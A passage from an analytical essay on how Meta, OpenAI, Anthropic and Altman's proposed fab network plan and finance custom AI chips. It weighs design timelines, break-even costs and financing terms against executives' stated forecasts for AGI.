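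This is a policy for acting under uncertainty, and Zuckerberg can follow it without believing in the early date. If superintelligence comes soon, a company without enough computers may lose its chance to build it. If it comes late, Meta can use the extra computers for ads and other products, or rent them out. On the July 2026 call, Zuckerberg said Meta was receiving offers for its computing capacity at well above what it had paid. With such offers, Meta would lose little by building too much, though it might find fewer buyers if every company overbuilt at once.

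He gave no date for superintelligence on that call either, though he spoke of getting closer to it. His most specific forecast was that within about five years, billions of people would almost certainly have a personal AI agent working for them day and night. He could have made this forecast whether he expected superintelligence in 2028 or 2035.

Meta's capital spending nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meta has placed large orders for Nvidia and AMD chips, filling its data centers with what it can get now while it develops its own chips. Under Patel's argument, we would expect this from a company that takes an early AGI date seriously.

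### Why the short cycle reveals so little

Duprey (2026), in *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*, reports an unnamed bank's estimate that MTIA could save Meta $8.5 billion that year. The estimate is plausible. If Meta installs one gigawatt of MTIA chips in 2027 at Mizuho's figure of $25 billion, comparable GPUs would have to cost $33.5 billion for Meta to save that much. MTIA would then be 25% cheaper than GPUs, well below the 44% saving that Coburn and colleagues found for recommendations.

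Four designs at $1 billion each would cost $4 billion, and Meta could recover that during 2027 even if the bank's estimate is double the true figure. MTIA 300 was in production by March 2026, which suggests work on it began around early 2024. Meta would then recover its money three to four years after starting, before the earliest dates Zuckerberg mentioned.

AGI could not take back most of this saving once Meta had the chips. Meta would have bought GPUs for the same work, and AGI would presumably have made those less valuable too. The main thing at risk is the money in designs that haven't reached production yet. If each design costs F, takes L years and follows the last one by c years, and Meta spends the money evenly, then:

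Money in unfinished designs = F · L / (2c)

If each design costs $1 billion and takes two years, Meta's six-month release cycle means it has four designs in progress at any time and $2 billion invested in them. A company that released one such chip every two years would have only $500 million at risk on average. The fast cycle puts more design money at risk unless reusing chiplets makes each design much cheaper. In return, Meta can change its plans twice a year, and each chip only has to suit the AI models of a much shorter period.

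Even $2 billion is only about 1.5% of Meta's capital spending for 2026. Ending the program would also leave Meta with orders it couldn't cancel, including whatever part of the Broadcom commitment is binding. But Meta could stop paying for new designs, while the owner of a half-built fab might have to keep paying for construction into the 2030s.

A single new design can also be worthwhile for a company that expects AGI soon. Suppose a design costs Meta $1 billion today and saves it a third of the bank's $8.5 billion figure during the third year. At a discount rate of 10%, that saving is worth $2.2 billion today, so Meta would break even if there were a 55% chance that AGI would arrive first and make the chip useless. Meta could look at the evidence again six months later, before paying for the next design.

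Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, described the company's wider plans in similar terms in July. Meta is trying to get as much capacity as it can in 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and later, it is building data centers and networks but waiting to choose servers until it knows what it needs. Li said that custom chips would give Meta "long-term strategic flexibility" and more leverage with suppliers. She also said that capacity available soon was generally worth more than capacity later, because the industry had built too little for the demand it already had. A company that expected superintelligence by 2028 would also value early capacity more.

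## OpenAI's chip with Broadcom

Unlike Google, Amazon and Meta, OpenAI has no large business from before ChatGPT to pay for its chips. In October 2025 it agreed with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators of its own design, when its revenue was heading for about $20 billion a year. Seetharaman (2025) reported in *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale* that new computing capacity cost more than $40 billion per gigawatt. At that price the plan would cost over $400 billion, roughly twenty times OpenAI's annual revenue.

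OpenAI (2025) announced that Broadcom would start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. The agreement was separate from a $10 billion order that Broadcom had disclosed a month earlier and that the press at first attributed to OpenAI. Broadcom's Hock Tan called the collaboration "a pivotal moment in the pursuit of artificial general intelligence".

In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled their first chip, Jalapeño. Samples were already running AI models in the lab, and OpenAI (2026) planned to deploy the first chips by the end of the year. It expects only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

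Tan told analysts on September 2 that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño during the previous quarter, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The shipments were probably samples or very early units, since only a week earlier OpenAI wrote in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that it was still qualifying the chip for production. Tan also said that a second version was close to tape-out and that work on a third had begun.

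TSMC makes Jalapeño, but Samsung may make some of its successors. In September, Harrison Kim, who runs OpenAI's Korean business, spoke of "joint production and research" with Samsung on next-generation chips. OpenAI did not explain which chip Kim meant, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*. A second foundry would give OpenAI some of the extra supply that Altman once hoped to get from a network of new chip factories. Based on C.C. Wei's estimate of how long it takes to switch foundries, a design started at Samsung in 2026 would reach full volume between 2029 and 2031, though his estimate may be somewhat long.

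### Selling answers in volume

Jalapeño is designed only for inference. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, but inference costs money for every answer, so an inference chip saves its owner money in proportion to the number of answers the owner supplies. A company that planned to reach AGI through a few enormous training runs, and cared little about customers in the meantime, would have started with a training chip.

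But an automated researcher would also need inference chips, because it would be a finished model running inference to read, write code and plan experiments. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, mentions interest inside OpenAI in coordinating a million attempts by a model at once. Jalapeño could be useful for that even if nobody outside the company paid for the answers.

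A chip produces an answer in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt, and its speed is limited mostly by how fast it can calculate. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and its speed is limited by memory speed, as happened when Meta tried a language model on MTIA 2i. Some companies use separate groups of chips for the two phases. OpenAI designed one chip, Jalapeño, for both, because the balance between them shifts as people's habits change, and chips set aside for the wrong phase would sit idle. Jalapeño's memory supplies 15.4 terabytes a second, about 75 times as much as MTIA 2i's.

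OpenAI designed the chip to do the most work per watt. Shan and colleagues explain that electricity for data centers currently limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does. If a new chip does 50% more work per watt, OpenAI can sell 50% more answers from the same site, provided it finds buyers.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, expects it will. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) appeals to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. She also describes the chip as a credible alternative that helps OpenAI keep its suppliers' prices in check.

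### How good the chip is

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on three open-weight models. At peak output, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and it returned complete answers 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI based the per-watt comparison on each chip's official power rating, which leaves out the rest of the server.

Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's lab, though OpenAI supplied the numbers. They call the comparison with Blackwell somewhat unfair because Jalapeño will compete with Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which was already starting to ship. The test also used single prompts of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000, which are much easier to serve than the long, many-step jobs AI agents do.

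Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than the best published Rubin results but only about as many per dollar, so Tan's claim that it costs half as much as a GPU looks optimistic for now. The comparison favored Rubin, however, because the Rubin systems used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. OpenAI had not yet added this to its own software. Shan and colleagues estimate a three- to fivefold saving from it, so Jalapeño could become much cheaper per token than Rubin, although Nvidia's software for Rubin will improve too.

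OpenAI needs to save only a small amount on each Jalapeño chip to recover the design cost. A rack of 128 chips, with the processors that control it, draws about 160 kilowatts, so a gigawatt supports roughly 800,000 chips, not counting power for cooling. Broadcom plans to supply 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, which would be about a million chips. If the design cost $1 billion, OpenAI would recover it by saving $1,000 a chip. If it saved $10,000 a chip, as in the earlier break-even calculation, it would need only 125 megawatts of chips to recover the cost.

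### What the nine months leave out

OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, but a summary at the top of its June announcement describes the nine months as the time "from design to production", which is far too short. Tape-out was in November 2025, and production is due to increase gradually during 2027, with most of the output toward the end of the year, according to Shan and colleagues.

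A good deal of work also came before the nine months. Shan and colleagues date the start of the project to the middle of 2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been working with Broadcom for 18 months, as Capital Brief reported, which puts the start slightly earlier. The whole program looks like this:

| Step | Date | Months from the start |
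|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts working with Broadcom | about April 2024 | 0 |
| The nine-month period begins | about February 2025 | 10 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 19 |
| First chips reach the lab | about May 2026 | 25 |
| First systems in use | planned by end of 2026 | 32 |
| Most of the 2027 output | late 2027 | 43 |

The nine months of design are about a fifth of the total time. The earlier estimate was that a capable newcomer would need two to three and a half years to get from the decision to the first usable chips in quantity. Despite the fast design, Jalapeño will be at the slow end of that range or just beyond it. Even if the design had taken no time, most of the chips would still arrive two years after tape-out.

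Manufacturing takes about six months of those two years. After that, engineers had to get the chip running, and by August OpenAI had sent the factory a revised version that does about 25% more work per watt. OpenAI is also collecting reliability data with its data center partners through January 2027. AI can help with some of this, particularly the software. OpenAI's engineers used its Codex coding system to get three models outside the original plan running well on the chip within two months. In selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

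It is hard to say how much AI shortened the design itself. OpenAI used its models to explore possible designs, speed up verification and improve the arithmetic circuits. It measured an 8% reduction in area for one type of calculating unit and 10% for another, but it hasn't estimated how long the job would have taken without AI. Broadcom's experience must have saved time as well, and Shan and colleagues also credit heavy spending, practical design choices and an excellent team.

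### What a faster design would change

Suppose AI does cut nine months from the time a company needs to get a chip into use. The earlier model assumed a $1 billion design that took three years to deliver, then saved $2 billion a year for two years, but became worthless once AGI arrived. That program broke even if the company's median AGI date was 2.8 years away. Shortening the delay to two and a quarter years lowers the break-even median to 2.1 years, so a company with a median of two and a half years would reject the slower program but approve the faster one.

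But rivals can also use AI to design chips faster, and if everyone releases better chips sooner, each design stays competitive for a shorter time. The first two rows below show the nine-month saving, and the other two also assume that the useful ordering period shrinks to one year.

| Delay | Years of savings | Design cost | Break-even median for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 | $1 billion | 2.8 years |
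| 2.25 years | 2 | $1 billion | 2.1 years |
| 2.25 years | 1 | $1 billion | 4.5 years |
| 2.25 years | 1 | $500 million | 1.7 years |

Unless AI also makes chips cheaper to design, a shorter ordering period more than cancels the gain from designing them faster. If AI makes design both faster and cheaper, a company can expect AGI very soon and still find a new chip worth designing.

OpenAI's second chip should show more of the benefit, because the company already has a team, software and a rack design. The second chip was nearing tape-out in September 2026, less than a year after the first, and Tan expects it to be in use during 2028. Jalapeño itself first benefits OpenAI in 2027. At a saving of $10,000 a chip, it recovers its design cost that year, about three and a half years after the work began.

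### How much of the 10 gigawatts is binding

In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom said they had long-standing agreements to develop and supply the chips, and had signed a term sheet for deploying the racks. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal, usually before the parties are bound to it. Morrison Foerster (2025), the law firm that advised OpenAI on the development and supply agreements, describes the dates for deploying the racks as "targeted".

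Part of the plan was firmer by June 2026. On Broadcom's results call that month, management described a "contractual commitment" to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, according to VectorShift. That is 13% of the agreement's total, and the remark doesn't make clear what OpenAI would owe if it took less. For 2028, Tan speaks only of "line of sight" to more than five gigawatts, a phrase executives use for sales they expect but may not have secured.

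If those forecasts hold, OpenAI will have 6.3 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and need another 3.7 in 2029, so the schedule is feasible in theory. Tan told analysts that Broadcom could ship many more chips than it forecasts, but he wonders whether customers will have buildings and power ready for them in time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

The reported budget was also too small for 10 gigawatts. People familiar with OpenAI's plans told reporters in October 2025 that the company would spend tens of billions of dollars on Broadcom's chips, according to Fortune (2025). An analyst on the September call put Broadcom's revenue at about $11 billion per gigawatt, while Mizuho estimated $25 billion per gigawatt for Meta's chips. At those prices, even $90 billion, near the top of the reported range, would buy only about 3.6 to 8 gigawatts.

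OpenAI has other 10-gigawatt plans as well, which makes its total easy to overstate. In September 2025 it announced a plan with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Ten weeks later, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement", as Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, a goal it had first set for 2029, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). Some of Broadcom's racks may well go into that capacity, so adding the three figures together could count some gigawatts twice.

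### Who pays

OpenAI's income doesn't cover purchases on this scale, so Broadcom is helping it borrow. In June 2026, Broadcom set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to fund more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said this would cover the difference between the labs' current cash flow and what they have to invest up front, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026).

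In October, Broadcom was arranging more than $50 billion for the OpenAI program, with Apollo and Blackstone among the lenders in talks, according to Yicai's *博通计划为OpenAI定制芯片项目融资逾500亿美元* (2026). The platform's first deal raised $35 billion for one gigawatt of chips for Anthropic. $50 billion would pay for about 1.4 gigawatts at the same rate, close to what OpenAI is due to receive in 2027.

Broadcom may also give residual value guarantees, under which it would cover some or all of the shortfall if the chips were worth less than an agreed amount at a later date. Thuener calls the guarantees modest and low-risk. But an analyst on the September call put Broadcom's maximum exposure on the first deal at about $29 billion, or 83% of the money raised, and Thuener didn't dispute the figure. That exposure is more than Broadcom would receive for the hardware, even on Mizuho's higher estimate of revenue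 per gigawatt.

A residual value guarantee is close to a direct bet on m, the share of their value that the chips keep. If AGI arrived in 2028 and made Jalapeño obsolete, Broadcom and the lenders could bear a large part of the loss. Their willingness to take part suggests that they expect the chips to hold their value for several years, or think a collapse very unlikely. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI expects, because OpenAI can order the chips without putting up most of the money. OpenAI would still owe any payments it had promised, but it might be unable to make them, as with its Amazon contract.

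### Altman's target for 2028

On October 28, 2025, two weeks after the Broadcom announcement, Altman said on a livestream that OpenAI was committed to developing 30 gigawatts of computing for $1.4 trillion. He hoped the company could eventually add a gigawatt every week. He also gave a target of March 2028 for a true automated AI researcher, but warned that OpenAI might miss it.

An automated AI researcher isn't necessarily AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. AI research is a small part of that work. But if machines could do the research, AGI might follow quickly, so it is fair to compare the chip schedule with the March 2028 target. That target no longer looks especially bold, since the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

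Jalapeño fits this schedule easily. OpenAI should recover the design cost before March 2028, Altman's target date for an automated researcher, and the 1.3 gigawatts due in 2027 will be running by then. More than five gigawatts are due during 2028. The remaining 3.7 would arrive in 2029, when an automated researcher would already have been running for a year or more, so the return on those last racks would depend entirely on demand after the target date.

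If a gigawatt costs K, works for n years and has to earn a return of r, it must bring in a yearly surplus after running costs of:

Required surplus = K · r / (1 − e^(−rn))

A gigawatt that costs $40 billion and lasts five years must earn about $10.2 billion a year, after operating costs, to return 10%. Tan estimates that a lab can earn $30 billion in yearly revenue from each gigawatt, though he has an obvious interest in a high figure. If half of that revenue were left after electricity, staff and other costs, the 2029 racks would have to keep 68% of their normal surplus to break even. Altman expects the capital cost of a gigawatt to halve over time, which would lower that share to 34%. The similar calculation for Google's servers gave 38%.

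For the whole 30 gigawatts, the required surplus is about $356 billion a year, nearly 18 times OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025. The formula overstates the surplus somewhat because buildings last longer than five years. Altman has said that OpenAI will eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue.

To expect such sums after 2028, OpenAI has to believe that automated research won't reduce the need for chips. Suppose it makes each answer g times cheaper to compute, and OpenAI passes the saving on to customers. Demand for computing then changes by a factor of:

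g^(ε − 1)

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If answers become ten times cheaper, customers will need 58% more computing if ε is 1.2, but 37% less if ε is 0.8, which would leave many of the 2029 racks idle. Friar's appeal to the Jevons paradox depends on ε being above 1. Nobody can measure ε for work that AI can't yet do, though the rapid growth in AI use as prices have fallen is encouraging.

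OpenAI also has to keep its customers. If Google and Anthropic developed automated researchers at about the same time as OpenAI, competition might push prices down to little more than the cost of running the chips. Owners of computing hardware would then struggle to recover what they had paid for it, even though the world would be using a great deal of computing.

The chip's design is less of a worry. New kinds of model could make a specialized chip useless, but OpenAI built Jalapeño to handle many kinds of language model, and Codex can already write much of the software that a new kind needs. The racks installed in 2029 will probably hold the chip's second or third version anyway.

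Altman's remarks suggest he expects computing to become more valuable as AI improves. Adding a gigawatt every week would cost about $2 trillion a year at today's prices, or $1 trillion if costs halved. Only an AI industry that had taken over a large share of the world's work could pay for that. An executive with this view could expect an automated researcher in 2028 and still want as many racks as possible in 2029.

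OpenAI may not have to decide yet. By September 2026, Broadcom had secured the supplies it needs for its 2028 forecast. On the same schedule, it would reserve supplies for 2029 around September 2027, six months before Altman's target. OpenAI could wait even longer to see how its research was going, unless Broadcom demanded a firm order first.

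## Anthropic, from renting custom chips to designing its own

Anthropic has one of the earliest forecasts for AGI and one of the latest chip programs. In February 2026, Dario Amodei gave even odds that his "country of geniuses" would arrive within one to three years. Six months later, the company confirmed that it was hiring a team to design its own chips. Its first chip will probably arrive after that three-year window ends. Until then, Anthropic is renting custom chips that other companies designed.

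### Renting Google's chips

Anthropic expects about one gigawatt of Google's TPUs in 2026 under an October 2025 deal with Google Cloud. Broadcom will supply another 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. When Anthropic (2026) announced the second agreement in April, it gave customer demand as the main reason. Its revenue had risen from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion.

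Anthropic was also the customer behind the $10 billion order that the press had attributed to OpenAI. Broadcom's Hock Tan identified Anthropic in December 2025 and said the order was for racks of Google's Ironwood TPUs. He added that Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion worth. The two orders total $21 billion, the amount Mizuho expected Broadcom to earn from Anthropic in 2026. Tom's Hardware was still linking the $10 billion order to OpenAI in April.

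The condition about commercial success in Broadcom's April filing could mean that Anthropic may take less if its business falters, or it may just be a warning to Broadcom's shareholders that a young customer might fail. Broadcom also wrote that the companies were still talking to operational and financial partners. Campbell and Pau think Broadcom's guarantee on the $35 billion financing for the first gigawatt is a risky way to increase demand for its chips.

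Broadcom is also lending to Anthropic directly. Under a contract that took effect on March 31, it will accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate the debt doubles in a little under eight years. If Anthropic's commercial success does not continue, Broadcom could lose the money it lent as well as a customer.

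### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic published these terms because it plans to sell shares to the public. Its amended prospectus of November 2 puts its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion of this whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it.

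The total covers about two decades, and the bills for the next year are much smaller. Anthropic expects to pay about $45.8 billion on its longer-term contracts in the year to September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that the company has $131 billion on hand. It could therefore survive a year or two of disappointing sales.

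Anthropic can also give up some of the capacity easily. It rents Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX under two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. From early 2027, either side can end them with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of other arrangements that allow termination or depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals.

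### A small chip team

Reuters reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was considering its own chip. On August 5, a spokesperson confirmed the plan to Business Insider and said the company would design the chip together with its future models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Designing them together would let Anthropic match the chip's memory to what the models need.

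Anthropic said it wanted Claude to run faster and more efficiently at the scale its customers require (Milwaukee Sun, *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*). *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) describes the plan as a response to the shortage of processors. But a new chip can't relieve a shortage in 2026. Anthropic will keep using hardware from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, according to *Anthropic to develop custom AI chips for Claude* (Mullick, 2026).

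One of Anthropic's job postings shows that it wants Claude to do part of the work. The company plans to build simulations in which Claude can learn to test chip designs. It is particularly interested in formal verification, which checks a design under every combination of operating conditions. This is a sensible place to start, since verification is a large part of the work and a computer can check the results.

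The other details come from press reports. In early November, The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* described a 15-person team that was already using Claude to speed up its work. The engineers reportedly estimate that Claude could make chip design faster than at Nvidia and AMD. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) points out that they based the comparison on estimates of how those companies work, not on measured times from similar projects. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, so it had a reason to make Claude look good at chip design.

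Anthropic has reportedly discussed manufacturing with Samsung, but it has not confirmed a foundry. SiliconANGLE expects an inference chip like OpenAI's Jalapeño, while 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) reports that the chips would also train Claude. Anthropic has given no date for its first chip.

OpenAI's program is a rough guide, with 32 months from its start to the first systems and 43 to volume output. If Anthropic started in August 2026 and kept the same pace, it would have its first systems in April 2029 and large numbers of chips in early 2030. Even if Claude did all nine months of the design work instantly, the first systems would not be ready until mid-2028.

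### Amodei's dates

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. He uses it for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks, with millions of copies running at once. This is a stricter standard than matching human experts, so he presumably expects AGI, as defined here, no later than powerful AI.

Most recently, Anthropic warned in its November prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its safety policy. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so this is better evidence than a remark in an interview. But lawyers also include many warnings about things that never happen, and the threshold is about faster research, which isn't the same as AGI.

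In the February interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at about 90% and, as more of a hunch, gave even odds for one to three years. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* suggested that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but might take considerably longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, Amodei thought they could come as early as 2026.

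His earliest date has therefore moved back by about a year since 2024. The statements are not quite comparable, because the date by which something *could* happen is earlier than the date by which it has even odds of happening. Still, every date he gave was within a few years of when he gave it.

Anthropic's employees seem to share his optimism. The company surveyed them in August 2026, the month it confirmed the chip team, and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. One such discovery would require much less than a country of geniuses, and people who expect little from AI rarely apply for jobs at Anthropic. But nothing in the survey suggests that the staff privately expect slow progress.

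### Why Anthropic didn't buy more

When Patel pressed Amodei on Anthropic's cautious buying, Amodei said he was much surer about the technology than about how quickly it would bring in money. Customers have to approve a new tool, fit it into their work and learn to rely on it. Even a country of geniuses might need a few years to earn trillions of dollars, though he found it hard to believe that the AI industry would not be earning that much by 2030.

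Amodei illustrated the danger with Anthropic's own growth. Revenue had been rising about tenfold a year and had reached roughly $10 billion. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have to commit well in advance to buying $1 trillion of computing a year, and since contracts last several years, it might owe $5 trillion. If revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would be $250 billion by then, a quarter of the yearly bill. Amodei thought even $800 billion of revenue would leave the company bankrupt.

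Kahn (2026) emphasizes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers make this worse because they can leave at any time, while the company's computing bills are fixed.

A simple rule shows how cautious a buyer with Amodei's beliefs should be. Suppose capacity costs a fraction p more at short notice than in advance. A unit ordered in advance always costs its price. If the buyer turns out to need it, the buyer avoids paying (1 + p) times as much later. Ordering in advance is therefore worthwhile only if:

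chance of needing the capacity > 1 / (1 + p)

With a 50% premium, Anthropic should order only capacity that it is at least two-thirds sure of needing. Even odds of powerful AI by early 2029 would therefore not justify ordering capacity that only powerful AI could fill. For those odds to be enough, the premium would have to reach 100% and revenue would have to follow the technology immediately.

If Anthropic couldn't get the capacity later at any price, it would lose the revenue instead. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company took in $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Ignoring other costs, that $2.07 of revenue per dollar of computing lowers the required chance to 48%, just under even odds. But neither version of the rule counts the risk of bankruptcy, which would make a sensible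 buyer more careful.

This caution proved expensive. Demand for Claude surprised Anthropic in 2026, and it rushed to find more computing, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which it says costs significantly more than the equivalent under its multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50%, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra, enough to design at least one chip. The extra cost contributed to an operating loss of $567 million, although a $2 billion charge for matching charitable donations contributed more.

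Revenue may even have kept to the path that Amodei was afraid to plan for. It grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. The same growth in the fourth would bring it to an annual rate of about $100 billion, although growth has been slowing. Patel was right that Anthropic would want more computing than it had ordered, but that doesn't make Amodei's decision wrong, because overpaying by a billion dollars or two is a small loss compared with owing $5 trillion.

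His answer also weakens the case that he secretly expects AGI much later. Someone who fully believed his dates could still buy cautiously if they were unsure how soon revenue would follow.

### A chip that may arrive after AGI

Amodei's range, counted from February 2026, runs from early 2027 to early 2029. If Anthropic moved at OpenAI's pace, its first systems would arrive two months after that range ends, and the program would earn back its cost around 2030. The earlier model, with a three-year delay and two years of savings, gives the share of the normal saving that the chip would have to keep after AGI.

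| Expectation for AGI | Share of the saving the chip must keep |
|---|---|
| Median three years away | 0% |
| Median two years away | 15% |
| Median one year away | 33% |
| Certain to arrive before the first chips | 37% |

Even someone certain that AGI would come first could approve the project if the chip kept two fifths of its value. The assumed saving of $2 billion a year is modest for Anthropic, about 4% of what it expects to pay on its longer-term contracts in the coming year.

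Anthropic has probably spent very little of the assumed $1 billion design cost so far. If each of the 15 team members costs $1 million a year, the team costs $15 million a year, or about two hours of the company's revenue. Suppose Anthropic spends $50 million on the first year and then decides whether to continue. If the finished program would be worth $1.7 billion after its costs, the first year is a good investment if the chance of getting that far is more than about 3%. Anthropic could make that bet without privately forecasting a late AGI. By Amodei's own odds, there is a 50% chance that powerful AI takes longer than he hopes, in which case Anthropic will need cheaper chips for years.

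The team could also be useful before it produces a chip. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own computing needs first, according to Forlini. A credible chip of its own would give Anthropic another option when it negotiates with them. On purchases of $45.8 billion a year, a 2% discount would save about $0.9 billion, nearly the whole cost of designing the chip.

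Starting chip design late can be consistent with expecting AGI early. If Anthropic expects Claude to do most of a chip designer's work by 2028, it has little reason to hire hundreds of engineers now. It needs a few people who can direct Claude, check its work and deal with a foundry. But rivals with equally good AI could do the same.

The hedge is the most convincing explanation for the chip team, mainly because the team costs so little. The team's existence is weak evidence about whether Anthropic thinks computing will be worth more after AGI, but the company's supply contracts are stronger evidence. The October prospectus included $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, much of it probably after Amodei's range ends. That capacity would cover its cost as long as each dollar spent on computing brought in at least 48% as much revenue as it did in the second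 quarter. A company that expected AGI to make computing nearly worthless would not have signed contracts like these without an easy way out.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan built around AI that improves AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Under such a plan, Anthropic would still need computers after powerful AI arrived. Some of its contracts starting in 2026 and 2027 last up to 20 years, so it could still be paying for computing in the 2040s.

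## Sam Altman's plan for a network of chip factories

Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all depend on chip factories owned by other companies. In late 2023, Sam Altman set out to raise money for new factories. The venture was code-named Tigris, according to GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions*. It would have tied up its backers' money for much longer than any custom chip would, but OpenAI dropped it within about a year.

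### Thirty-six factories

Altman was already looking for investors when OpenAI briefly ousted him in November 2023, and he resumed the effort after his return. Ludlow, Bass and colleagues reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (2024) that he had talked to SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, and to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The talks with G42 alone concerned $8 billion to $10 billion. Altman thought the industry had to act immediately to have enough chips near the end of the decade. He had the lead time about right, since C.C. Wei's usual estimate implies that a fab started in 2024 would reach full output between 2027 and 2029.

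In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a far larger sum, $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Investors would supply the money, existing foundries would run the fabs, and OpenAI would promise to be a major customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion*. Altman hoped to raise the money in the Middle East and have TSMC build the fabs, preferably in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure*. He did not publicly confirm the sum, but he wrote on X that the world needed more fabs, energy and data centers than anyone was planning to build.

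The chip industry's sales in 2023 were only $527 billion. Hutcheson, in *Sam Altman’s $7T play to save the semiconductor industry*, calculated that $7 trillion was about 300 times the cost of one very large fab. An expert in GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s wish on a $7 trillion star* doubted that enough people knew how to run that many fabs.

But Palazzolo reports in *No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips* that Altman privately described the figure as everything the participants would have to invest over some years, including land and power for data centers. Altman asked TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and others to build 36 factories, not 300, according to heise's *Sam Altman wanted 36 new chip factories from TSMC and others*, which relays a *New York Times* report. TechSpot reports that in one early version of the plan, the United Arab Emirates would have paid for several at $43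 billion each. At that price, 36 fabs would cost $1.55 trillion, or 22% to 31% of the total, which supports Palazzolo's account.

At TSMC, one executive reportedly found the idea so absurd that he called Altman a "podcasting bro". There were good practical reasons to refuse:

- $1.55 trillion was 52 years of TSMC's capital spending at its 2024 rate.
- If three quarters of the money went on tools, the fabs would need twelve years of the world's spending on chipmaking equipment, which forecasters put at $97 billion for 2024.
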